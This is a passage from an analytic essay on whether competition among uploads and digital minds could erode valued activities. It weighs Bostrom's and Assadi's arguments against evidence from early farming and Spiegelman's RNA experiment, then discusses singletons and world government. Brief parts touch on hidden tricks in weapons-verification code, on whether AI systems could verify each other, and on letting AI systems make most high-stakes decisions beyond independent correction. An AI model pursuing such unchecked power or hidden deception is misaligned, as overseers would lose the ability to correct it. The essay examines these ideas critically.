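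It is less clear how much people could do about such losses. MacAskill observes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that altruists who care about the future mostly work on survival, and suggests that they should perhaps try to make the future better instead. But he admits in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the case depends on finding convincing things to do, and that his proposals are so far only possibilities that nobody has examined deeply.

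He also estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ), and he attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is only one person's estimate. Even if he is right, two thirds of the variance will remain after 2100, so later generations will still have much to decide.

The priority claim is therefore strongest where people already know how to reduce a risk of extinction and can do so without deciding other questions. A health ministry that has to choose between monitoring new diseases and studying how to tax uploads should monitor diseases. The claim is weaker when governments negotiate over who may own the Moon's minerals, because their agreement could set a precedent for how people divide up the stars, even if none of the negotiators is thinking that far ahead.

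## Is the argument too speculative to act on?

A sceptic can accept every inference in the whimper argument and still say it depends on too many guesses about the far future to guide decisions today.

Researchers can check the part of the argument that concerns the past, though. If competition has never led a society to an outcome that hardly anyone wanted, we have less reason to expect it to do so later. In a 2023 Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that many bad changes in history don't seem to have been anybody's decision. *The choice transition*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares the present with what people in the 1870s probably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren, which didn't include nuclear weapons or climate change.

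But people in the 1870s couldn't foresee nuclear weapons, so this comparison may be better evidence about ignorance than about competition. Assadi relies mainly on a much older case, the spread of farming.

### Did competition spread farming?

In Assadi's account, farmers outnumbered foragers because farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over it. This is an example of competition overriding what people wanted only if farmers displaced foragers, rather than teaching them a better way to live, and multiplied even though their lives were worse than foragers' lives.

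Some researchers estimate that early farmers got less food for each hour of work than foragers did. This doesn't contradict Assadi, because food per hectare matters more in a contest over land. Fifty foragers who need a whole valley to feed themselves will find it hard to hold it against five hundred farmers, even if the farmers work longer hours.

There is good genetic evidence that farming arrived in Europe with new people. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three hunter-gatherers who lived there around the same time.

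In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites to estimate how the population of Italy and the surrounding islands changed. It began to grow about 8,100 years ago, when farming arrived, and peaked some 600 years later. They also estimated people's heights from their thigh bones, since height is a rough guide to childhood diet and health. Average height was lowest about 6,500 years ago, well into the farming period.

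Many other regions have a similar record. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from several continents. Men in South Asia became about 9 centimetres shorter after people there began producing food, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

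But farming may not have caused all of this decline. In Parkinson and colleagues' data, people had been getting shorter since the last ice age, and the decline became steeper about 9,000 years ago, centuries before the first farms in the region. In some other places, height stayed the same or rose when farming began. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, so the newcomers might have been shorter even with the same food.

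In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) accounted for ancestry by comparing the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Early farmers were shorter than predicted, perhaps partly because of poor nutrition or disease. So the evidence that early farmers were less healthy is fairly good, at least for Europe.

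A way of life that makes people ill can still spread if it also gives them more children. The Agta of the Philippines are an example. Some have settled, while others still move from camp to camp. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that settled mothers, who do more farming, have 7.7 children on average, while mobile mothers have 6.6. If children survived at the same rate in both groups, the settled group's descendants would outnumber the mobile group's by nearly five to one after ten generations. Settled Agta have more disease and higher mortality, but fieldwork suggests that their extra births more than make up for their extra deaths.

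Something similar may have happened in the Stone Age. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which births rose first, early farming populations grew by 1–2% a year, and deaths then rose until they matched births and growth stopped. At 1% a year, a population grows about twentyfold in 300 years. By the time growth stopped, the farmers would have held the land, and their descendants would have had the poorer diet and the new diseases without the growth.

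This is good evidence that competition can spread a practice that harms the people who adopt it. It is weaker evidence that those people would have refused it, since height doesn't measure whether they enjoyed their festivals or felt safer in a village. Assadi grants in the interview that the example may be wrong and farming may have been better. There are no memoirs from the period, and he claims only a "plausible big picture account".

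The precedent also applies less to a society that can coordinate. No Stone Age group could have decided for all humanity whether to farm. *The choice transition* argues that the obstacles to choosing the long-run future are now a matter of degree rather than kind. And farming didn't lead to a whimper. People's heights eventually recovered, though it took about 240 generations in Central and Southeast Europe.

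### Spiegelman's experiment

A laboratory experiment from the 1960s is a simpler example of how much selection can remove. It used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. In nature, the RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. For *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA in a test tube and supplied the enzyme and raw materials themselves, so the RNA no longer had to do anything except get copied quickly.

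After 20 minutes, they moved 0.02 millilitres of the 0.25-millilitre mixture to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times and gradually cut the interval to 5 minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first were most likely to reach the next tube.

The tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria after the fourth transfer, less than two hours into the experiment. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its genome, and the number of new molecules was growing 15 times as fast as with the original. Most of the gain came from the shorter length, since the same amount of material makes about six times as many molecules at 17% of the length. The enzyme also produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as before.

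(Popular accounts often give a more dramatic figure. *Viruses and Evolution*, for instance, reports a reduction from 4,217 building blocks to 218 in 74 generations. That would be a loss of about 95%. The 83% in the original paper would leave roughly 700.)

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala applies the result to people. Humans tell stories and enjoy each other's company partly because limits on their bodies, minds and surroundings have made these habits useful. If technology removes the limits, he argues, people who drop these habits will outcompete everyone else, as the short RNA outcompeted the original. He expects that attempts to prevent this will fail.

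The analogy holds in one important respect. The virus needed the ability to infect bacteria in nature, but lost it once its environment stopped rewarding it. Friendship might be lost in the same way if it stopped being rewarded.

In other respects the analogy is poor. Mills and colleagues gave the RNA everything it needed, while uploads in a competitive economy would have to support themselves by doing difficult work, which would put them under pressure to keep complex abilities. The experiment also doesn't illustrate Bostrom's argument. He deliberately sets aside futures in which evolution makes life simpler, because he wants to show that valuable things could disappear even while complexity increases.

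There is also an obvious physical reason why a shorter molecule takes less time to copy, but nobody has found a comparable reason why a mind without friends should do more work. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a feature that has become a burden, not whether friendship would become one.

Even the RNA, which lost all three of its genes, kept the sequence by which the enzyme recognises it, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. What it kept depended on the conditions. When researchers added a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA became more resistant to it over 25 rounds. When Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) restricted the supply of one building block, a different variant appeared after ten transfers.

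Whoever controls the conditions of selection can influence what survives. In a talk abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Maarten Boudry suggests that AI evolution may resemble domestication more than natural selection. If so, AI systems would tend to evolve in ways that suit people. But breeders compete too, and a farmer who prefers slow-growing chickens may lose business to one who raises faster-growing birds. Control over selection helps most when those who have it are free to choose what to select for.

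### Costly practices that last

Competition does not always remove practices that put people at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is restrictions on nuclear power, which he argues many countries could relax to use more energy without the medical bills and lost working hours that pollution causes. He admits that the example is controversial, but thinks most readers can come up with their own. In the interview he also gives the examples of bans on genetic engineering and the choice to have no children.

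Some decisions also last a very long time. Assadi mentions constitutions and many features of the world religions, which have lasted even though they don't seem to be the most competitive arrangements possible. He quotes John Adams, later the second American president, who wrote in 1787 that the new American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". More than two centuries later, the United States still has a president, a Senate and a House of Representatives.

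A practice that looks wasteful may be useful in a way that outsiders miss. Assadi describes hunters in Canada who used bones to divine where to look for caribou. The bones made the choice random. If the hunters had kept returning to their favourite places, the caribou would have learned to avoid them. The weekly day of rest may also be more useful than it looks. In 1929 the Soviet Union began to abolish the common day off so that its factories could run without a break, and in 1940 it went back to a seven-day week with Sundays free.

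Religions that have lasted two thousand years have outlived many rivals. Some of their features may have helped them spread, and others, such as the date of a festival, may take almost no resources to maintain. The survival of these features doesn't show that a society can keep something that takes a lot of resources.

A restriction's economic cost can also be too small to have had much effect yet. Suppose a restriction lowers a country's economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After 50 years, the country is about 5% poorer than it would have been, which its government may hardly notice. After 1,000 years, it is 63% poorer. Nuclear power has existed for less than a century, so we can learn little from restrictions on it about what competition would do over a thousand years, especially if the present "dream time" of abundance ends.

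The examples refute a crude version of the argument, in which competition quickly eliminates everything inefficient, but they are weak evidence against a slow version.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid advantageous practices that hardly anyone wants. Strong coordination between independent states could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked without fear of its rivals. This third possibility has happened on a small scale. Farmers displaced foragers from most good land on the continents, but for thousands of years they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. Some of the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean still live by hunting and gathering.

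If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three will be missing:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Here are two readers with different expectations.

| | Doubtful reader | Confident reader |
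|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No strong coordination, given no world government | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No strong defensive advantage, given neither | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound | 0.24 | 0.008 |

The doubtful reader has to accept at least a 24% chance of an evolutionary future, while the confident reader's lower bound is below 1%. Assadi uses these numbers to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't recommend any particular ones. To get the bound below 1%, a reader must be about 80% sure of each protection in turn, or 99% sure of one of them.

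The formula assumes that competition is certain to prevail if nothing on the list stops it, which might be false. Competition may be too weak to change much, or the activities people value may give enough competitive advantage to offset the resources they use. If the doubtful reader gives competition a 70% chance of prevailing when nothing on the list stops it, the bound falls from 24% to about 17%.

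On the other hand, the true probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might fail to prevent an evolutionary future, or might collapse. Assadi points out that even a government that ruled for a million years would last for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

Readers can easily get the conditional probabilities wrong. If mistrust between countries prevents a world government, it will probably prevent strong agreements too, so the figure for "no strong coordination" should be higher than it would be without that information. But if easy defence has stopped anyone from conquering the world, a strong defensive advantage becomes more likely, and the last figure should be lower.

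Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI before competition has had its full effect. If the doubtful reader puts that chance at 10%, the 17% figure falls to 15%.

None of this establishes whether the result would be bad, because Assadi defines an evolutionary future by how it comes about. If half of such futures fell drastically short of what was possible, the doubtful reader's estimate would be about 7.6%. The same adjustments would give the confident reader 0.25%. These estimates still differ by a factor of thirty, and no available evidence shows which is more accurate. The formula is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but it can't measure the danger.

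### Chains of guesses

A sceptic might use the same arithmetic to argue that a whimper is unlikely, since adding details to a story can make it more convincing while making it less probable. If the argument has five uncertain steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

One reply is that several routes lead to the same end. Someone who thinks uploading is impossible may still worry about AI systems or colonists in space. But all the routes depend on the claim that what people value would use more resources than it brought in. If that claim has only a 50% chance of being true, the overall probability cannot exceed 50%, however many routes there are. A sceptic should therefore focus on this claim rather than on uploads, because every route depends on it.

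Assadi replies that the alternative, in which humanity chooses its future, is speculative too. People would have to coordinate far better than they do now, learn a great deal about the long-run effects of their choices, and make the result last. Anyone can break that story into five uncertain steps as well. He concludes that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, which is a much weaker claim than saying that such a future is likely.

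### Unpredictable effects

Other critics doubt that anyone can usefully influence the distant future, even if the danger is real. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He considers the chance that later events will cancel the effect of a present action. If that chance is 1% a year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Tarsney finds that longtermism may survive the challenge, but that the case for it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

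This is a serious problem for any plan to prevent a whimper. A treaty that limits the copying of uploads would have to last as long as the competition it restrains, and no treaty has lasted even a small fraction of that time. The problem is less serious for the prediction itself. Even though a demographer can't say who will have children in 2300, they can say that a group with twice as many surviving children will become a larger share of the population. Selection is a tendency of this kind and doesn't depend on any one event having lasting effects.

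Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, distinguishes two ways of being clueless about the consequences of an action. If I help someone across the road, I might change who meets whom, and therefore who is born centuries later. I have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so I can ignore them. In harder cases, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, a strong global institution might stop competition from destroying what people value, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. We can't decide whether to build one just from knowing that a whimper is possible.

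A third critic, David Thorstad, argues that a high level of risk can make it less valuable to reduce risk now. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe every century, forever. It would survive nine more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century would raise the average to ten. With a risk of 1% a century, the averages would be 99 and 100. Either way, making this century completely safe adds only one century to humanity's expected future.

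In the same way, if competition threatens what people value in every century, a generation that holds it back for a hundred years gains about a hundred years. Efforts to prevent a whimper are worth much more if they work permanently, or if the danger is concentrated in one period. Bostrom thinks the danger is concentrated, because early choices may put civilisation on a path it can't leave. But this is another conjecture, so using it to answer Thorstad makes the argument depend on one more uncertain claim.

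Thorstad has also complained that people arguing about existential risk tend to retreat from scenarios that can be checked to ones that can't. Whimpers are especially open to this complaint because they are further in the future than most other risks and show fewer signs beforehand.

### What agnosticism supports

Bostrom's claim is more modest than many of these criticisms assume. He wants people to be agnostic about whether evolution will go well, instead of confident that it will. The rest of his argument, that only control over our own evolution could prevent a long-term disaster, applies only if future conditions make the bad scenarios the default. To refute him, a critic would need positive evidence that competition will preserve what people value.

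But agnosticism alone doesn't justify much action, because people can't prepare for every disaster that nobody can rule out. A whimper deserves more attention than an arbitrary possibility because the mechanism behind it is familiar. Selection has removed useless features from living things many times, and the history of farming suggests that it can also make people's lives worse. However, this evidence doesn't establish how likely the danger is, and it would be a poor basis for a drastic step such as creating a world government.

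The argument is strong enough to justify cheaper measures. A government could fund research on what makes digital workers productive, or avoid permanently giving away unclaimed star systems before anyone knows who will use them. These steps would be worth taking even if a whimper scenario had a 1% probability, provided they cost little and could be reversed.

### What would change the odds

Some relevant evidence may arrive fairly soon. If companies ever employ digital minds, they could compare workers who have friends, games and varied days with copies who have none. The worry about endless drudgery would be much weaker if the first group did better over long periods on the same hardware, and stronger if the second group did just as well for less money. Neither result would show whether the workers were conscious, since there is no accepted test for that, so the scenario in which nobody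 experiences anything would remain hard to assess.

Another test comes when a country gains a clear advantage by dropping a restriction that other countries keep. Competition is weaker than the argument supposes if the others keep theirs for generations, and stronger if they give way within a few years. A country that lifts a ban because new evidence shows the ban is pointless doesn't count either way.

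In the interview, Assadi recommends a research note that disputes that groups with high birth rates must eventually make the whole population grow. If more of these groups follow the Hutterites towards smaller families, that would be evidence that culture can outpace selection among humans. It would be weaker evidence about uploads, because their copies start with the original's values.

New archaeological finds could also weaken the farming precedent, for example by showing that the shortest early farmers came from communities that were just as short before they took up farming.

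The best evidence would be a record of how digital minds change over many generations of unrestricted competition. But that record could exist only after the competition had begun, and if Bostrom is right, it might then be too late to stop it.

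## Could such a future be prevented, and at what price?

If the best evidence about competition between digital minds will arrive only after that competition has begun, anyone who wants to prevent a whimper has to act on weaker evidence. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that evolution leads to one of the bad scenarios by default, and uses a process of elimination to look for what could change its course.

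Bostrom doesn't think evolutionary theory makes preventing such a future hopeless, because intelligent agents can learn to interfere with selection. But they would have to act together, because anyone who chose on their own to keep living well would lose ground to agents who only worked and multiplied. He sees only two ways to avoid this. People could stop such agents from arising, or change the conditions so that those agents no longer win.

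### Preventing unwanted types

Copying errors are the easier part of the problem, since engineers could check each copy against the original. In tiny self-copying machines, they could also encrypt the instructions, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it.

But new types can also arise without copying errors. Mental modules taken from different uploads may behave unexpectedly when connected. An upload who gains a new ability may start to want new things, and another may join a movement that cares only about growth. To prevent all this, a society would have to forbid its members to learn, improve themselves or reorganise, and Bostrom rejects such a world.

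Perfect prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would presumably make as many copies of themselves as they could, and give up leisure if that helped. Bostrom can think of no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. A government could refuse to let them upload, but they would have good reason to hide their intentions, and one in a million might be enough to defeat the ban.

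He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main strategy. He would still use it where the harm is clear and a ban would have few downsides, such as by outlawing the building of powerful artificial intelligence with goals hostile to human values.

### Changing what pays

The remaining option is to change the conditions of competition. Some people might object that this props up the weak, but Bostrom replies that society already helps determine who is strong.

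Bostrom doesn't want to make every environment favour eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and devote some resources to activities worthwhile in themselves. Other agents may be harmless or very useful, just as many other species are useful to humans. Only those that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic agents are dangerous.

A government could ban the practices that give dangerous agents their advantage, such as buying mental functions from outside suppliers. Bostrom thinks a tax would be more efficient. Suppose an upload saves 50 units of income by renting an arithmetic module for her accounts, and 2 by renting a language module to write to her friends. Under a ban, she loses both savings. If each rental is taxed 10 units instead, she keeps renting the arithmetic module but writes her own letters. The government can use the revenue to subsidise uploads who keep a whole mind, and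 adjust the tax rate until they thrive.

However, the tax office would have to identify eudaemonic agents, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Employers would also look for the cheapest way to qualify for the subsidy. If it went to any worker who played music, employers might have each copy play one note a day.

### Would a free market be enough?

An economist might question the need for a subsidy. People who value good lives can spend their own money on them, and investors can save now and live well later. Governments don't normally tax investment to get people to enjoy themselves more.

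Bostrom answers with the same three problems that limit what property rights can protect: theft, changing preferences, and free-riding on a public good, which people can enjoy even if they didn't help pay for it.

Free-riding is a problem even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. Say that a million people would each pay up to 100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents exist in the far future, and that the project would cost each of them 20. Everyone would be 80 better off if they all paid. But one person's contribution funds only a millionth of the project, which is worth 0.0001 to that person, so each of them keeps the 20. A compulsory tax would solve this.

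Preventing theft and free-riding is a familiar reason for having a government. Preventing changes in people's preferences is a less convincing reason, because the preferences of voters and officials can change too. After a few centuries, a government founded to protect friendship might consist of people who don't value friendship. A constitution could slow this change, but only if later officials couldn't easily amend or ignore it.

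### Why one society could not do it alone

The tax slows the growth of whoever pays it. In the earlier example, two groups have equal wealth, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 4%. If the government takes 10% of the first group's returns and gives the money to the second, both groups grow by 4.5%, and their shares stay equal for as long as the policy lasts. After 500 years, the second group is about 11 times as rich as it would have been without the subsidy.

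But by then, a rival society that starts with the same total wealth, grows at 5% and pays no such subsidy will be about 11 times as wealthy as the two groups together. If all the growth rates were ten times as high, this would take only about 70 years.

Protecting a smaller group would slow a society's growth less. If the slower group owned only a tenth of the wealth, a 2% tax on the faster group's returns would be enough to keep both groups' wealth growing at the same rate, 4.9%.

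| Years | Size of the rival if the protected group owns half the wealth (society = 1) | Size of the rival if it owns a tenth (society = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 2.6 |
| 2,500 | 150,000 | 11 |

A society can therefore delay falling behind by protecting less, but it can't prevent it. These figures are only an illustration, and Bostrom gives none, but they show why he thinks a local power can't control evolution. Selection would resume among societies instead of individuals. Societies that subsidised good lives would eventually be pushed aside, die out or give up their subsidies, unless the subsidies also made them as productive as possible. Competition would favour such subsidies anyway.

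He concludes that only a singleton could prevent such a future, because it would have no outside competitors. A war over resources might end in a permanent alliance that amounted to a singleton, but he would prefer creating one directly, without the war.

### What a singleton might look like

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two powers that such an order would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it could control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, since they could become its rivals.

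A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a lasting alliance of the leading powers. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed.

Bostrom's least familiar example is a moral code that enforces itself. Its followers would treat one another better than they treated outsiders. For example, an upload might be able to raise her output by 5% by giving up her friends, but followers of the code would refuse to trade with her if she did. She would lose far more than she gained if nine tenths of her customers followed the code, but she might come out ahead if only a few did. Such a code could therefore hold once most people followed it, but it would be hard to start.

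Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. People have gone from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Assadi is less sure, because no state has ever ruled the whole world. National elites might gradually merge into a global one, as Hanson has suggested, and very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. Or one country might gain a sudden economic lead and conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar surge raising a country's share from 15% to 95%.

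A singleton that spread through space would also have to enforce its laws at distances where an order takes thousands of years to arrive. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the laws, including a law that all descendants must share that desire. The checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved. If 1% of colonies defected in every generation, only 37% of lineages would still be loyal after a hundred generations. If the rate started at 1% and halved each generation, about 98% would stay loyal indefinitely. However, the remaining 2% could do a lot of damage if they expanded faster than the rest, so the singleton might have to wait until its methods were almost perfect before sending out colonists.

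### Agreements between rivals

Assadi, whose probability calculation depends on three possible safeguards, counts strong coordination between independent powers as an alternative to world government. Bostrom would call such an alliance a singleton if it were stable enough, so the two disagree less than they seem to. But whether one body has to control all the world's weapons matters in practice.

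People do sometimes manage shared resources without a ruler. Assadi's example, from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody spoiled anyone else's catch. They drew lots for the places, and then everyone moved along by one each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because anyone who took the wrong place would meet the person whose turn it was.

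States have also coordinated successfully, for instance to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and no country could have taken over the world by cheating. In the tax example, however, a society that secretly dropped its subsidy could outgrow all the others.

One obstacle is that rivals may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Two countries might agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. Assadi describes a proposal, made originally for climate treaties, in which each country deposits a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. This might work for ordinary treaties, but it would be much weaker where the reward for cheating was permanent control of a galaxy, since no deposit could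 be large enough. Rivals might instead build robots together to enforce the treaty, if each could be sure the other hadn't tampered with them.

That is hard to verify even for a short computer program. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write code that looks harmless to expert readers but contains a hidden trick. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament organisation, on a scenario in which inspectors check that a country is dismantling real warheads. To keep the warheads' design secret, a program compares each object with a reference measurement and reports only whether they match. Entrants had to make the program work properly in tests but later accept fakes, so that a country could claim credit for destroying weapons it had kept. The winner did this by changing how much of the data the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material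 could pass as a warhead.

Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what had been proved. Inspectors of digital minds would face a much harder task, since they would have to predict a mind's behaviour from its internal workings. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi answers that if those systems resemble today's, they may learn little more from the code than we learn from a brain scan. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

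Coordination would be easier if everyone wanted the same things. A socialist and a conservative who both want to help the public may disagree mainly about which policies work, and better social science could help them agree. Growing wealth might help too. Rich neighbours are more tempting to rob, but rich people have less use for another dollar, and Assadi quotes research by Ben Garfinkel suggesting that the second effect is stronger. But this research reflects how present-day humans feel about money. A locust, which uses everything it has to expand, would never have enough, so the argument fails for the competitors who cause the most concern.

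### Strong defence

Assadi's other alternative, a strong defensive advantage, requires no agreement. In the tax example, the society would still be an eleventh of its rival's size, but the rival couldn't overpower it. North Korea is a rough real-world parallel. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul, so it has far more influence than its wealth would suggest.

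North Korea also shows that defence protects any way of life, good or bad. If a well-defended society tortured its digital workers, nobody could rescue them. Defence would not settle who gets unclaimed space, either. A society that wanted its share might have to put off living well until it had expanded, and Assadi doubts that people would be willing to wait.

Nobody knows whether mature technology will favour the defender. Assadi mentions one case where physics might settle the matter. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that they can no longer affect each other. Competition between them will then be over, but it may already have determined who lives in them.

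### The dangers of world government

A world government able to protect music from competition for a million years could also keep a dictator in power that long. Caplan considers this a greater danger than many of the problems people want a world government to solve. In a post for Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if power passes to successors who still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, such a regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind. A regime that ruled the world would not have this problem. He concluded that "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government."

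In another post for Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork. If he is right, and a world government of any kind has a 25% chance of emerging in that time, then there is a one in five chance that it would become such a regime.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, is more reassuring because it considers several of the necessary steps unlikely. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But a singleton built to control evolution would already dominate the world, and its founders would have designed it to last, so a dictator would only need to take it over.

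*Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, a paper from the libertarian American think tank the Cato Institute, points out that people who disliked a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. It also argues that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

Bad government is easier to correct when other countries exist. If one country ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to places where things work better. Bostrom concedes that a bad singleton would lack all these checks. Caplan adds that such a singleton could let science and industry stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might want to, because a society that never changes is easier to control.

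Bostrom argues that a good singleton could contain a variety of societies. This would help only if those societies could compete in some ways but not others. For example, a world constitution might let regions compete for residents by offering better schools, but forbid them to attract employers by allowing uploads to work without rest. Present-day federations do something similar when they set a common minimum wage. But regions would look for loopholes, and the central authority would have to keep closing them without taking control of everything.

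In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson worries that global governance may make the world as a whole more likely to decay. He observes that many kinds of systems grow and improve with time, while others decay and die. When a company becomes slow and muddled, a newer one can take its customers, but nothing could replace a world government in this way. If it eventually collapsed, competition would resume, possibly among people much less able to coordinate than their ancestors.

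A world government with bad values might be worse if it were competent, because it could achieve terrible goals everywhere, whereas an incompetent tyranny may not last. Hanson has long promoted futarchy, in which a society chooses its goals and uses betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. He had suggested that a world government run this way might prevent civilisation from collapsing. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

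Bostrom acknowledges at the end of his 2004 paper that a singleton might reduce some risks but increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. He treats the question of which policies people should support now as a separate one. A cruel and permanent tyranny could be worse than a whimper, because a world without consciousness contains no suffering. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

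### Would deliberate effort achieve anything?

There is also a danger of paying this price for nothing. Assadi measures how tractable a problem is by how much an effort to solve it would lower the risk:

Tractability = *P*(value erosion) − *P*(value erosion, given an effort to prevent it)

He suspects that efforts to prevent value erosion would have little effect. People who fear it tend to believe that competition shapes history and that leaders' decisions matter little. If they are right, their own decisions to prevent it will also matter little.

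The size of the danger is a poor guide to the value of preventive work. Someone might consider two views of history equally likely. In the first, competition determines the outcome, and there is a 60% risk of value erosion that no effort can change. In the second, choices matter, and the risk is 10%, which a serious effort would halve. The overall risk is 35%, but the effort would lower it by only 2.5 percentage points, because most of the danger comes from the case where prevention is impossible.

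But competition could also be easy to redirect at first and very strong once established. This is closer to what Bostrom believes. On that view, the danger is high, and so is the value of acting early. An agreement on copying might be easy to reach before anyone has uploaded a mind, and almost impossible once a trillion copies depend on the right to multiply.

History gives this view some support, since governments have sometimes acted early and together. States limited CFCs within decades of learning about the damage they cause, and many countries restricted human cloning before anyone built an industry on it. However, those governments didn't have to give up much, while a limit on digital workers might mean giving up most of a country's potential growth. Assadi's objection is therefore strongest against plans that require large sacrifices for a very long time, and weaker against early rules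 that hardly anyone yet has a reason to break.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent proposals concern AI, and several resemble Bostrom's taxes and subsidies. In 2025, researchers who fear gradual disempowerment suggested taxing the revenue AI systems generate and using the money to support people and subsidise human participation in important fields. They would also limit the property AI systems may own and give ordinary people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that limiting AI would often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more valuable it was, the harder companies would try to evade the limits. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps while people look for something better.

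Others worry more about locusts, and would consider forbidding anyone to create agents with such values or to settle space without restriction. This would require far less control than managing all competition, because most other agents would gain from an agreement not to waste resources. But somebody would still have to inspect every new mind and stop the dangerous ones before they became powerful. Some who think this may be necessary still find it frightening, partly because the actual authority might be much worse than the one they had in mind.

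*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) emphasizes timing, since rivals may accept an agreement only while nobody knows who will win. Such an agreement would not need a world government at first, but it would need a means of enforcement once a signatory had the technology to ignore it.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) recommend influencing lock-in as well as existential risk. One way to do this is to postpone permanent decisions, so that people don't yet have to know which values should win. But delay helps only while no one else can make those decisions for them, so it too depends on an agreement or a strong defence.

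In the most far-reaching proposal, also from 2026, Bentham's Bulldog suggests letting morally reflective AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. If all those systems reached the same values, they could coordinate as a singleton does, without anyone having to conquer the world. But they would also share any mistake in their reasoning, and there might be no independent power left to correct it.
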